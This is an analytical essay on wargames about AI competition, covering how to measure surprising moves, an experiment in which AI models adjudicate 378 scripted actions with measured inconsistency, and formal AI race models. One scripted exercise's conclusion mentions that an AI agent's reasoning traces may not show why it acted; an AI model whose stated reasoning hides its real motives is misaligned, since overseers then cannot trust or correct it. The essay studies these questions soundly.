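Rules also direct attention to subjects that players would otherwise avoid. In Intelligence Rising, people with technical backgrounds tended to focus on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business focused on governance and markets. An election roll makes engineers consider voters, and a technology tree makes lawyers consider what a lab needs before it can build a better model. Players in a fully open game can go a whole session without considering cybersecurity or computing power, whereas the facilitators of Intelligence Rising credit its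 structure with showing players how much both matter.

By 2024, the designers were surprised to find that the game's deliberately exaggerated pace of AI progress had been more accurate than their own estimates. No player proposed this pace during play. The designers had written it into the rules, which forced everyone to take it seriously.

Fixed rules limit players to the elements the designers included, though. If none of a game's 40 cards concerns inspection, no combination of them yields an inspection deal. This is a serious limitation for modeling AI competition, where new actors and new kinds of leverage keep appearing. But the idle government teams in Intelligence Rising show that an open format doesn't reliably supply the missing elements either. The later policy tree might have helped those teams, but readers can't tell from the article because the study leaves out every game that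 used it.

### Measuring surprise

Organisers could answer much of this question by counting the moves nobody predicted. Before the session, the designer and a few outside experts each write down the moves they expect and seal the lists. Afterwards, two people who did not play read the log and sort every move into a type, such as "offers inspection" or "poaches a research team". The share of moves that appear on nobody's list measures how far the game went beyond what informed people expected.

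A second figure estimates how much remains undiscovered. Statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

chance that the next move is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all moves

In an invented example, ten matrix games about AI competition produce 200 moves, and 24 types of move occur exactly once. The estimate is 24 / 200, or 12 per cent, because each of those 24 moves would have been new to someone who had seen the other 199.

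An organiser can also use the figure to decide when to stop. If ten more games bring the total to 400 moves, and only 16 types have been seen exactly once, the estimate falls to 4 per cent. Further games with the same scenario and similar players would then bring out few new kinds of move, so the organiser would do better to change the scenario or the players.

The formula assumes that each move is drawn independently from the same unchanging mixture. In a wargame, however, players copy what worked last turn and respond to their opponents, and a move that makes no sense in the first turn may be obvious in the fifth. Suppose that, besides the 24 types seen once, another six types account for 16 moves, but each appears in only one of the ten games because a single group had an unusual idea and kept using it. The basic formula ignores these 16 moves because their types occur more than once.

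It is safer to remove one whole game at a time and count its moves whose types appear in none of the other nine. This example has 24 + 16 = 40 such moves across the ten games, so about 20 per cent of the moves in a new game would be of types not seen in earlier games. This version assumes only that the games are independent, which is more plausible if different people play each one. Even then, a facilitator who runs all ten and describes previous sessions to new players would undermine that assumption.

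Both figures depend on how finely the coders divide moves into types. If they decide that 12 of the 24 rare types are variations on common ones, the basic estimate halves to 6 per cent. They should therefore agree on the categories in advance, code the log independently and report how often they disagree.

Rating how useful a move is is even harder. Green's five raters only had to compare listed options with known outcomes, and their agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts judging whether a new move in an AI race is clever or silly would have no known outcome to compare it with. They should at least rate the move before they learn whether it succeeded on the dice roll.

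The published study of Intelligence Rising describes patterns and gives example moves but doesn't include a full log, so these figures can't be calculated from it. The Long Game Project's exercise on the Hugging Face break-in has a detailed enough log, but most of the moves came from scripts.

The designer of a rule-bound game has already listed every possible move, so single moves are a poor basis for comparing it with an open game. Coders would have to look at plans instead, such as two or three moves that a player makes for one purpose, and apply the same categories to both games. A rule-bound game might do well on this measure because its cards allow many combinations.

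The comparison should also include a group that does not play. Its members would get the same briefings and the same amount of time, and would list every move they could think of for each actor. Green and Armstrong's work suggests that they would predict the players' choices badly, but they might still produce a longer and stranger list. If the list contains most of the moves that the players later make, playing against opponents has added very little.

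## How far the same move gets the same result twice

Suppose two groups play the inspection game, and in both the trailing government offers the deal. In one game the inspectors move into the data centre, and in the other the lab's security staff turn them away. Anyone drawing a lesson about AI agreements from that difference first needs to know what caused it. The players may have made different arguments, the adjudicators may have set different odds, the dice may have fallen differently, or something earlier in one game may have changed the situation.

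### Players, dice, adjudicators and history

Even when two players make the same move, one may remember to mention the lab's need for electricity and the other may forget. The same person can also be inconsistent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even Americans struggled to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Their participants also arrived knowing more about AI risk in later years, so a game in 2024 was not a straightforward repeat of one in 2020.

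If a move decided by dice has probability p of succeeding, two plays of it give different results with probability 2p(1 − p). Two groups could make identical arguments for an inspection deal, agree that it has a 70 per cent chance, and still get different results 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). This variation is deliberate, and anyone who knows the odds can allow for it.

Adjudicators add unstated variation. One umpire might give the deal a 50 per cent chance of success where another gives it 70, and a single umpire's estimate might move from 50 to 70 over the course of a day.

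Each result becomes a fact that later moves depend on. If six rulings each have a 70 per cent chance of success, two plays agree on any one ruling 58 per cent of the time, but on all six only about 4 per cent of the time. After the first difference, the players face different situations and start to make different moves, so fewer and fewer of their moves have a counterpart in the other game.

Dice also hide an umpire's inconsistency. An umpire who gives the deal a 60 per cent chance in half the games and 80 per cent in the other half lets it succeed in 70 per cent of games overall, the same as an umpire who always says 70. An organiser who replays the game with fresh dice and counts successes can't tell the two apart. But players hear the odds, and someone told 80 per cent will probably roll, while someone told 60 may spend a turn preparing. In a group that uses no dice, the inconsistency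 directly affects the results.

### The adjudicator as the dominant player

Downes-Martin calls adjudicators the dominant players because of how much they decide. In a game about a tank battle, physics and the records of many small engagements limit the possible outcomes, and the adjudicator only has to pick one. In a game about something new, the adjudicators decide what could happen, then what does happen, and then who finds out. If they want to steer the players towards the sponsor's problem, they also have to guess how the players will react. In effect, they make the rules during play "from a position of ignorance".

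Organisers often respond by giving the adjudicators expert advisers. Downes-Martin asks why those experts are not playing instead. Robert Rubel, then a dean at the Naval War College, suggested that a game may need realistic logistics or cyber operations without being about them. Downes-Martin accepts this but warns that side issues can then dominate the game. For example, an expert on electricity grids who advises the umpire of an AI game could make every plan depend on the power supply.

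Dice and open argument reduce the umpire's control in a matrix game, but the umpire still usually sets the odds and decides what success leads to. If an umpire gives every treaty a 30 per cent chance of success and every theft of a model 70 per cent, most treaties will fail and most thefts will succeed, whoever is playing. Repeating the game many times averages out an umpire's random inconsistency but not a fixed belief, so if the umpire is consistent, ten repeats would make this pattern look like a finding.

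Downes-Martin draws his evidence from psychology, not from counts of rulings. In the research he cites, the least competent quarter of people typically placed themselves in the second-highest quarter, and experienced people overestimated their control over events that involve chance. In his notes for a 2011 talk, he concludes that games about new ideas fill up with non-experts who believe they are experts.

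In the forum report by Burns and colleagues, Pellegrino explains that expert adjudicators at the Naval War College do follow rules, but each expert has built those rules from personal experience. Players then dispute the results because their own experience suggests something else. Time pressure makes consistency harder. With two moves a day, his adjudicators get about two hours to do the job, and in one large game players submitted an average of 683 orders per move.

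A matrix game has far fewer moves, but the umpire has to rule on each within minutes. Dstl warns that this can cause "significant variation" in how umpires judge similar actions, both between games and within the same one. An umpire's knowledge and worldview can bias the rulings, and asking the whole group for odds may only reinforce the views its members already share. Poor records make this worse. If the umpire gives an inspection offer a 70 per cent chance of success in the second turn and a similar offer 50 per cent in the fifth, an analyst with no record of the umpire's reasons can't tell whether the situation had changed or the umpire was tired.

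Dstl's slides give no figures for any of this. They describe the way their author had most often seen matrix games run, and say that good design can fix many of the problems.

Fraud is also a concern in a field where nobody expects repeats to agree. In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017) borrow three risk factors that a study of scientific fraud found in nearly every case: the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked where individual experiments are not expected to be precisely reproducible. The group stresses that these conditions don't prove anyone has cheated, but advises against letting a sponsor or an important stakeholder adjudicate. For AI games, this would mean that a lab paying for a game about treaties should not set the odds that treaties hold.

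### Ruling again on the same 378 actions

To measure the adjudicator alone, Epstein took nine scripted games from the exercise on the Hugging Face break-in and changed only the adjudicator. The players and moves stayed the same, and every action kept its original arguments, resources and die roll. Each game has 42 actions, for 378 in total. Epstein published the results in October 2026.

The action from Epstein's worked example, with its stated chance of 60 per cent and its roll of 10, succeeded under the published rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, then ruled on it without the rulebook. It set the difficulty at 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same action failed with the same 10 on the die. Epstein counted such changes under four kinds of adjudication:

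- The rulebook calculated the odds, with no judgement involved.
- Under semi-rigid adjudication, an AI judge started from the rulebook's number, could adjust it within limits, and had to explain why.
- Under free adjudication, an AI judge set the number itself and treated the player's stated odds as just another claim.
- A panel of four AI judges each ruled freely, and the median of their odds decided.

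Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 served as the single judges and also sat on the panel with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6. About six weeks after the first runs, Epstein had both single judges rule on the same actions again to measure their noise floors, the share of outcomes each one changed the second time. The rulebook's noise floor is zero because a formula always produces the same result from the same inputs.

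| Adjudicator | Noise floor | Outcomes that differ from the rulebook's, of 378 | Net change in successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, semi-rigid | 2.9% | 19 | −13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, semi-rigid | 6.1% | 18 | +8 |
| Opus 5, free | 15.9% | 47 | +9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, free | 13.5% | 44 | −20 |
| Panel of four | Not measured | 40 | +8 |

Both judges were much less consistent under free adjudication, where they had no rulebook number to start from. Opus was less consistent in all nine games. Gemini was less consistent in six and equally consistent in the other three. The judges had the same information under both methods, so the difference comes from whether the rulebook or the judge set the difficulty.

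The noise floor also indicates how far the odds moved. If a judge gives the same move a 70 per cent chance one time and 55 per cent another, the outcome changes only if a 20-sided die lands on one of the three faces between the two targets, which happens 15 per cent of the time. A noise floor of 15.9 per cent therefore means the odds shifted by about 16 percentage points on average, close to a whole grade on the scale in Balagan's rules, such as the step from a normal argument to a strong one.

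Replacing Opus with Gemini as the judge changed 7.7 per cent of outcomes under semi-rigid adjudication and 17.5 per cent under free adjudication. Much of that change would occur even if the two judges were equally generous about every action, because each is inconsistent. Under free adjudication, asking the same judge twice changed nearly as many outcomes as switching to a different company's model. To correct for this, Epstein subtracts the average of the two judges' noise floors, which leaves a gap of about 3 percentage points under either method, but nine games are too few to confirm it.

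Changing the adjudicator made little difference, but that does not necessarily count against Downes-Martin. Two AI models that learned from much of the same text may share beliefs that a lab executive and an arms-control lawyer would not. He is also concerned about errors that adjudicators share, which agreement between them cannot rule out.

Leaving the rulebook's difficulty unchanged does not fully explain why semi-rigid judges were consistent. Gemini kept that difficulty in 93 per cent of its semi-rigid rulings and Opus in only 16 per cent, yet Opus had the lower noise floor. An adjudicator can evidently use a lot of judgement and still rule consistently, as long as it starts from the same difficulty each time.

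Semi-rigid adjudication still rewards exaggeration, as the rulebook does, because the judge starts from a number based on the player's own claim. Gemini's semi-rigid difficulties followed the players' claims closely, with a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would mean that a higher claim always lowered the difficulty in proportion. For the panel the correlation was +0.09, so a player would have gained almost nothing by exaggerating. Semi-rigid adjudication would be more attractive if the starting number didn't come from the player.

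### Why the success rate looks steady

Of the 378 actions, 271 (72 per cent) succeeded under the rulebook and 279 (74 per cent) under the panel. The panel changed 40 outcomes for a net increase of 8 successes, so it must have turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Comparing only the success rates would therefore understate how much the choice of adjudicator mattered.

In a game about AI competition, two adjudicators can have the same success rate but produce very different outcomes. If one lets a treaty succeed and a theft fail, and the other does the reverse, both report one success in two moves. The first game ends with inspectors in a data centre and the second with a stolen model. Organisers who want to check an adjudicator therefore have to compare rulings move by move.

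Some of these differences from the rulebook are noise. Under free adjudication, each judge departed from the rulebook on about 12 per cent of outcomes. The judge's own inconsistency would explain all but 4 to 5 percentage points of this. The panel's figure cannot be corrected in the same way because Epstein did not run the panel twice.

Here, the panel's disagreements did not show which rulings were fragile, although Epstein had expected them to. Mouat's advice to record the spread of estimates suggests a similar expectation, since a group split between 30 and 90 per cent seems less reliable than one that agrees on 50. The panel's outcome differed from the rulebook's in 9.1 per cent of the cases where its members were closest together, 10.9 per cent of the middling cases, and 10.5 per cent of the cases where they were furthest apart. The correlation between spread and a changed outcome was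 0.02.

Epstein concludes that the spread doesn't show when a panel is unstable. This slightly overstates the test result, which is that disagreement did not predict departures from the rulebook. If the panel were run a second time, its most divided rulings might still change more often than its others. Until somebody tests that, a facilitator can use the spread to see what people disagree about, but shouldn't treat a narrow spread as a sign that the ruling is reliable.

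The judges' reported confidence did not work as a warning either. Panel members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. The lowest confidence any member reported was 0.56 out of 1, well above the 0.4 threshold for being unsure. Because they were never unsure, even about the politics of an AI incident, the AI judges were probably not reporting their uncertainty well.

### What this means for a game of 42 rulings

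If changes are independent of one another, a noise floor of 2.9 per cent means that repeating all 42 rulings in a game has about a 29 per cent chance of changing none of them (0.971⁴²).

| Noise floor | Average number of changes | Chance that nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 1.2 | 29% |
| 6.1% | 2.6 | 7% |
| 13.5% | 5.7 | 0.2% |
| 15.9% | 6.7 | 0.07% |

With the same moves and the same dice, even the most consistent judge would reproduce a whole game less than a third of the time, and under free adjudication an exact repeat would almost never happen. For a game this long to have an even chance of repeating exactly, the noise floor would have to be about 1.6 per cent.

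The changes may not be independent. Each judge saw its own earlier rulings in the game, so one unusual ruling could lead to others. If changes cluster in this way, the averages stay the same, but more games will repeat exactly than the table suggests, and the rest will contain more changes.

The timing of a change also matters. Seven roles act in each turn of this exercise, so the first turn has seven rulings. The chance that at least one of them changes is 19 per cent at a noise floor of 2.9 per cent, and 70 per cent at 15.9 per cent. A changed result in the first turn would affect the decisions people make over the next five turns, and they wouldn't know that the ruling could easily have gone the other way.

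The dice still cause more variation than the umpire. Under the rulebook, these actions had an average success chance of 74 per cent. If every action had that chance, rerolling the dice would change about 16 of the 42 outcomes, and somewhat fewer if the chances varied. It therefore makes little sense to worry about an umpire's consistency while drawing conclusions from one set of rolls. An organiser can calculate the dice's effect from the log, but needs a second set of rulings to measure the umpire's.

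### How many rulings a conclusion depends on

A sponsor wants to know whether these changes affect the conclusions. The original exercise reached four conclusions, and Epstein traced each one to the rulings that produced it. He then applied each new set of rulings to the same moves and counted the games, out of nine, in which each conclusion still held.

| Conclusion | Rulings behind it | Games, under the rulebook | Games, under AI adjudicators, including repeats |
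|---|---|---|---|
| Actors adopt a condition on releasing future agents | 190 | 9 | 8 to 9 |
| The lab lets outsiders investigate a phase it had kept in-house | 76 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| The next generation of agents resumes the earlier agents' work | 15 | 6 | 6 to 9 |
| Investigators concede that an agent's reasoning traces may not show why it acted | 11 | 8 | 7 to 8 |

The first two conclusions depend on running totals that many actions contribute to. At a noise floor of 15.9 per cent, a repeat would change about 30 of the 190 rulings behind the release condition, but some changes would raise the total and others lower it. The last two conclusions depend on one particular action succeeding. Each game has fewer than two relevant rulings, and nothing would offset a change in one of them.

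The conclusion about the next generation of agents was the least stable. The panel found that these agents resumed the earlier work in all nine games, compared with six under the rulebook. On their first runs, every judge that changed this result raised it, which made the published figure look cautious. When Epstein ran the judges again, the result fell for three of the four combinations of judge and method and rose for the fourth. The seemingly consistent difference from the rulebook was therefore partly noise.

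Epstein suggests, as a hypothesis, that anyone reporting on a game should count the rulings behind each conclusion. This is a good habit, but the count alone doesn't predict how stable a conclusion is. The conclusion with 11 rulings behind it never moved by more than one game, while the one with 15 moved by three. How close each ruling was to going the other way must matter too. An action with a 95 per cent chance that succeeded on a roll of 19 can support a conclusion better than three even bets that happened to succeed.

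The same check applies to reports about AI races. A finding that rivals stole the leading model in most games may rest on one theft ruling per game, all made by the same umpire. A pattern of companies putting speed ahead of safety in dozens of separate decisions doesn't depend on any single ruling, though a biased umpire could still have encouraged it.

### What the experiment leaves unmeasured

All the judges were AI models, and nobody has measured how much a human umpire's rulings would vary if they judged the same actions repeatedly. Human umpires could be more consistent, because they know the whole game and can remember their reasons. The AI judges saw only the scenario brief, the standard of evidence, the action with its arguments, the actors' resources, and their own earlier rulings. But people also get tired, and they respond to who is speaking and how well. Human consistency will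 also be hard to measure, because an umpire who rules on the same action an hour later will remember the first ruling.

Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI rulings. This would be the first comparison with human rulings, but a rough one. If the wargamers differed from an AI judge on 4 of the 40, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 23 per cent. Because no record exists of how often such actions succeed in the world, the comparison would show which rulings two experienced people prefer, although Epstein describes it as the only test of which rulings are right.

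That gap limits everything else in the experiment. The noise floor measures how much rulings on the same move vary, not how good they are. A formula gives the same plan the same odds every time, even when it gives good odds to an absurd plan, so an organiser who chose an adjudicator only for its low noise floor would always choose a formula.

The evidence also comes from one scenario, about an investigation rather than a race. The repeats used the AI companies' default settings, and the companies may have updated their models during the six weeks between runs. Part of the noise floor could therefore come from model updates rather than from inconsistent judging by the same model.

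The biggest omission is the effect of early results on later moves, because the players follow a script and don't react when a ruling changes. Epstein scripted them deliberately, because if players reacted, it would be impossible to tell whether a difference in the fifth turn came from the adjudicator or from everything that followed an earlier ruling. The exercise also fixes the effects of success in advance. In an ordinary matrix game, the umpire often decides these too, and could be just as inconsistent about them. Whole games at a table would therefore probably diverge more than these figures suggest.

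### When the reasons matter more than the results

Many wargamers would say it matters little whether the same move gets the same result, because results aren't the purpose of a wargame. Pellegrino wants attention on the players' decisions, and the summary of the forum where he spoke says the real power of wargames lies in the players' deliberations and the range of outcomes they identify. Participants at the forum agreed that adjudication should produce plausible outcomes for players to plan around, not predictions.

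This is a good answer when the useful material appears before the dice roll. In the inspection game, the home government's player argued that inspectors could help a competitor copy the model. A sponsor who had not considered this risk learns of it whether the umpire gives the deal a 50 or a 70 per cent chance of success, and whether the deal succeeds or fails.

The Japanese navy's wargames before the Battle of Midway in 1942 are a more serious example. Downes-Martin recounts that the possibility of American aircraft carriers appearing on the fleet's flank came up in the games, and that the navy's leaders discounted it. The carriers did appear there. The games had exposed the danger, though they could not have predicted the American decision, and a careful analyst could have asked why senior officers were so sure the danger didn't matter.

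However, Downes-Martin doesn't think analysts should simply write down the players' reasons instead of their results. He cites experiments in which people confidently gave wrong explanations for their own decisions. He would rather infer what players believe from how they interpret one another. The Naval War College tried this in a 2009 game about nuclear deterrence. Its analysts compared the message each side meant to send with the one the other side received, and the reaction each side wanted with the one it got.

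That method would suit AI competition well. Suppose the trailing government means its inspection offer as reassurance, and the home government takes it as an attempt to steal the model. The analyst can record this misunderstanding before anyone rolls the dice, so the finding doesn't depend on who adjudicates. A real government may also learn more from it than from the result of the roll.

The answer that only the discussion matters fails when a report counts outcomes. An author who writes that agreements collapsed in six of nine games is relying on rulings, and so can't dismiss a question about the umpire. The answer also gets weaker as the game goes on, because earlier results determine what there is to discuss. If the lab turns the inspectors away in the first turn, nobody will argue about what to do when they find a hidden fault in the model. Part of this appears in the forum's summary,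 which says that adjudication matters in deterrence games because of the messages that actions send.

To recover the missing discussion, it would be better to go back to the ruling, reverse it, and have the players continue from there than to ask them what they would have done if the deal had gone through. Downes-Martin's argument suggests that their answers would be unreliable, because people are poor at predicting their own decisions when the information changes.

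## What can be compared across games and with formal race models

Suppose inspectors enter the data centre in one run of the inspection game, and the leading lab then delays its next model. A sponsor who wants to know whether inspections slow AI races can run more games or use a formal race model, which gives the same answer every time. The formal model is the better place to start, because working through one shows what a game's record must contain for the two to be compared.

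### A race model worked through

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model that several later race models build on. (Stuart Armstrong is not the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong.) In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

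A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is ε × s × e / µ. But the team already wins one race in n, and in those races a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the cost are equal:

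s × e / µ = 1 / n, which gives s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With two teams and µ and e both set to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams and the same settings, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous. Halving the enmity, e, removes the risk with two teams and cuts it to 60 per cent with five.

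With two teams, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each knows the other's capability. The stronger team then knows how close its rival is, and it takes the fewest precautions when the two are nearly level.

Nobody can measure enmity or µ in a real lab, so the 80 per cent figure is not a forecast. The useful result is the direction of the change, which a reader can trace to a particular assumption. This also makes the model easy to extend, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), for example, uses the same race model to study a promise by AI firms to share extreme profits.

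### Two models from RAND

In RAND's prisoner's dilemma report, two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline speed and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country gets there first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

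Accelerating alone therefore adds (0.5 − x) × (A − B) to a country's payoff and subtracts c. With invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain before subtracting c is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table gives one country's payoff for two values of c.

| Shared cost | Both hold back | It accelerates alone | Only its rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
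| c = 20 | 60 | 56 | 24 | 40 |

When c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both accelerate and get 50 instead of 60. When c is 20, each country does best by holding back if its rival does too. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, and the countries' problem is to reach the better one.

RAND also models the race over many rounds, where each round has a chance p of ending without AGI. Until AGI arrives, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. Suppose each country picks one speed and keeps to it. In the c = 10 example, mutual restraint is stable if a country earns at least 6 × (1 − p)/p more per round by holding back alongside its rival than by racing alone. This threshold is 6 when p is 0.5 but about 0.7 when p is 0.9, so restraint is much easier to sustain when AGI seems far off.

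The report lists eleven assumptions that later work could change. One is that accelerating helps a country win the race. Accelerating might instead cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows the country down.

In Root's single-round model, the United States and China choose instead between cooperation and sabotage. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. He then adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

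Repetition can help cooperation in one RAND model and harms it in the other. Models also give different results about catastrophe. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe is, whereas in the RAND report a large enough shared loss makes mutual restraint stable. A reader can at least compare the assumptions of two mathematical models and look for the one that causes the difference, although being mathematical does not make the models themselves comparable.

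### Finding a place for the inspectors

The inspection deal has no obvious place in the Armstrong model because the trailing government is not a team, and a team's only decision is how careful to be. To include the deal, the model would have to drop its assumption that teams cannot commit to the safety levels they choose.

If inspectors hold one of two labs to full safety and the rival lab knows it, the rival can stay ahead without cutting many corners. With µ and e still at 1 and capabilities unknown, the rival's best choice is a safety level of about 0.82. It then wins two races in three, and the overall chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider this case, but these results follow from their scoring and payoffs.

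The inspected lab also does better, although it wins only a third of the time. Its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because half of its wins used to end in disaster. Nobody in the game gave this reason for accepting inspection, but the trailing government's player could have used it.

Besides binding the lab, the deal gives the trailing government access to the newest model. If that makes the government a serious third competitor, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent under the basic formula. Inspectors might also reveal how capable each lab is, which by itself raises the two-team risk to 67 per cent. The deal therefore makes the race safer through one assumption and more dangerous through two others, and the modeller has to decide how strong each effect is. The players argued about much the same thing when the home government objected that inspectors could help copy the model.

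The race model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) can include inspectors more easily. In each round, developers either follow or ignore safety precautions, and they share the market in proportion to their speed. Those who ignore precautions may be found out and earn nothing. Suppose ignoring precautions doubles a developer's speed. Against a careful rival, the developer then takes two-thirds of the market instead of half. If the chance of being found out is 10 per cent, its expected share is 60 per cent, but if inspectors raise that chance to 40 per cent, its expected share falls to 40 per cent. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and the prize for finishing first, the developer does better by following precautions once the chance of discovery exceeds 25 per cent.

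In the single-round RAND model, inspectors would change what a country believes about its rival. When c is 20, a country should hold back only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that its rival will. Inspectors who raise its confidence from 70 to 90 per cent would therefore lead it to hold back. When c is 10, they would not change its decision, because accelerating is the better choice even against a rival that is certain to hold back.

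RAND also describes a repeated version in which both countries accelerate permanently if either one breaks the agreement. This works only if each can see what the other has done. The report says that real countries would need some way to verify this, but in the model they always know. Because the model treats verification as perfect and free, it can't help anyone decide whether to offer electricity in exchange for inspectors.

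Race models differ on whether openness is good. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. In the Armstrong model, hidden capabilities make the race safer. The first model is about maintaining restraint over time and the second is about a single choice of precautions, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But advice to a minister on whether inspectors should publish their findings could depend on which model her adviser had read.

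### What a game's log lacks

A good log of the inspection game records each action, the arguments, the odds and the result, but this is still much less than the formal race models specify.

| What a comparison needs | Formal race model | Matrix game log |
|---|---|---|
| Available moves | A complete list | Only the moves that players made |
| Value of each outcome | A number for every player | Written objectives with no common scale |
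| Odds | For every path | For the actions that players tried |
| Effect of one factor | Change it and solve again | Play again, with other things changing too |

Without a fixed action space, an analyst can't tell why players didn't make a particular move. If no player proposed merging the two leading labs, they may have thought it was a bad idea, or they may never have thought of it. In the RAND model, a country can only accelerate or stay at the baseline, so a country that accelerates has rejected the baseline.

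Without payoffs, it is hard to tell which RAND case a game resembles. A player's objectives might be to stay ahead of the rival power and to avoid an AI disaster, but one can't infer from them how much added danger she would accept for a better chance of being first. That tradeoff distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma from a coordination game. Her moves are only weak evidence of it, since she may have accelerated because she expected others to.

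The odds also don't show what would have happened if a ruling had gone the other way. If the log gives the inspection deal an even chance, for example, the reader knows only that it could have failed. With six actors and six turns, the game has 36 rulings. Even if the players never changed their planned moves, these could come out in 2³⁶ ways, or about 69 billion, and the log describes one of them. In reality the players would have changed their moves, so most of the other paths contain actions that nobody has thought of yet.

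In the Armstrong model, it is easy to change one factor alone, such as by raising the number of teams from two to five. But adding three labs to a matrix game also gives every player less time to speak, creates new alliances and brings in three more people with their own opinions. If safety gets worse, the reason may be one of these changes rather than the added competition.

This table makes the models look good, but a player came up with the inspection deal, and the models could include it only after someone changed their assumptions. In *Wargames as Data*, Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) warn that models with built-in assumptions about rationality can produce "perfect, but perfectly inhuman results". They also point out that many models take their inputs from a small pool of experts and so reflect those experts' biases. A model's precise result therefore holds only for the moves and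 payoffs its author assumed, and a game's much richer story holds only for its players and adjudicator.

Games and formal race models can agree on the direction of an effect. In the RAND report, a larger first-mover advantage makes acceleration more attractive, and participants in the institute's Two Moonshots exercise reasoned the same way. This agreement mildly supports both, though people who work on the same subject may share assumptions.

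### How many games a comparison needs

An analyst who wants rates instead of directions needs many more games. Suppose labs delay a dangerous model in 30 per cent of games without an inspection body and in 50 per cent of games with one. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of announcing a difference when none exists, and they want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80 per cent power. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 below come from those two choices:

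games per condition ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

That makes about 180 games. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising drew on 43 games played over four years. At that pace, 180 games would take about 17 years. If they had split the 43 between two versions of the game, they would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference between 30 and 50 per cent. They could have reliably distinguished 30 per cent from 70 per cent, but few policies have such a large effect.

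Halving the difference between two rates roughly quadruples the number of games needed to detect it. Distinguishing 30 per cent from 40 per cent takes about 350 games per condition.

The formula also assumes that the games are independent. If each facilitator runs ten games of one version, and the facilitator's habits give those games' results a correlation of 0.1, the organiser needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many games, or about 170 per condition instead of 90. Having every facilitator run both versions avoids most of this increase, since a generous facilitator then raises the rates for both.

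Comparing games by different designers is harder still. One designer might count a month's delay while another counts only a cancelled launch, and running more games would not remove that difference.

### Games built as experiments

Some researchers have obtained large enough samples by designing wargames as experiments. They randomly assign people to versions that differ in only one respect and repeat the game many times.

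The International Crisis Wargame is about cyber attacks on nuclear command systems. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports results from 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional country whose neighbour had seized some of its territory. Some teams learned that they could disable the neighbour's nuclear command system, some that the neighbour could disable theirs, some both and some neither. Each team wrote a plan and chose from sixteen listed actions, then faced a second scenario with higher stakes.

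No team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario. In the more serious one, they were used by 21 per cent of teams that had the cyber weapon and no weakness, 11 per cent of teams that had both the weapon and a weakness, and no team without the weapon. Overconfidence in the weapon turned out to be more dangerous than fear of a weakness, which the researchers had expected might provoke an early strike. If the teams were evenly divided, about six teams make up the 21 per cent and three the 11 per cent, so the gap may well be due to chance.

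The teams had no opponent and nobody adjudicated their plans. This removed the umpire's inconsistency and let the researchers compare every team's plan directly. But a team never found out whether its plan worked, and nothing it did in the first scenario affected the second. The inspection deal could not develop in such a game, because nobody would be there to object or make a counter-offer.

Even so, some players went outside the list. In the second scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams that had not received the cyber weapon included it in their plans, often as the central element. This complicates the experiment, because part of the comparison group behaved as if it had the weapon. It is also one of the most interesting results, and the researchers would have missed it if the form had offered only tick boxes.

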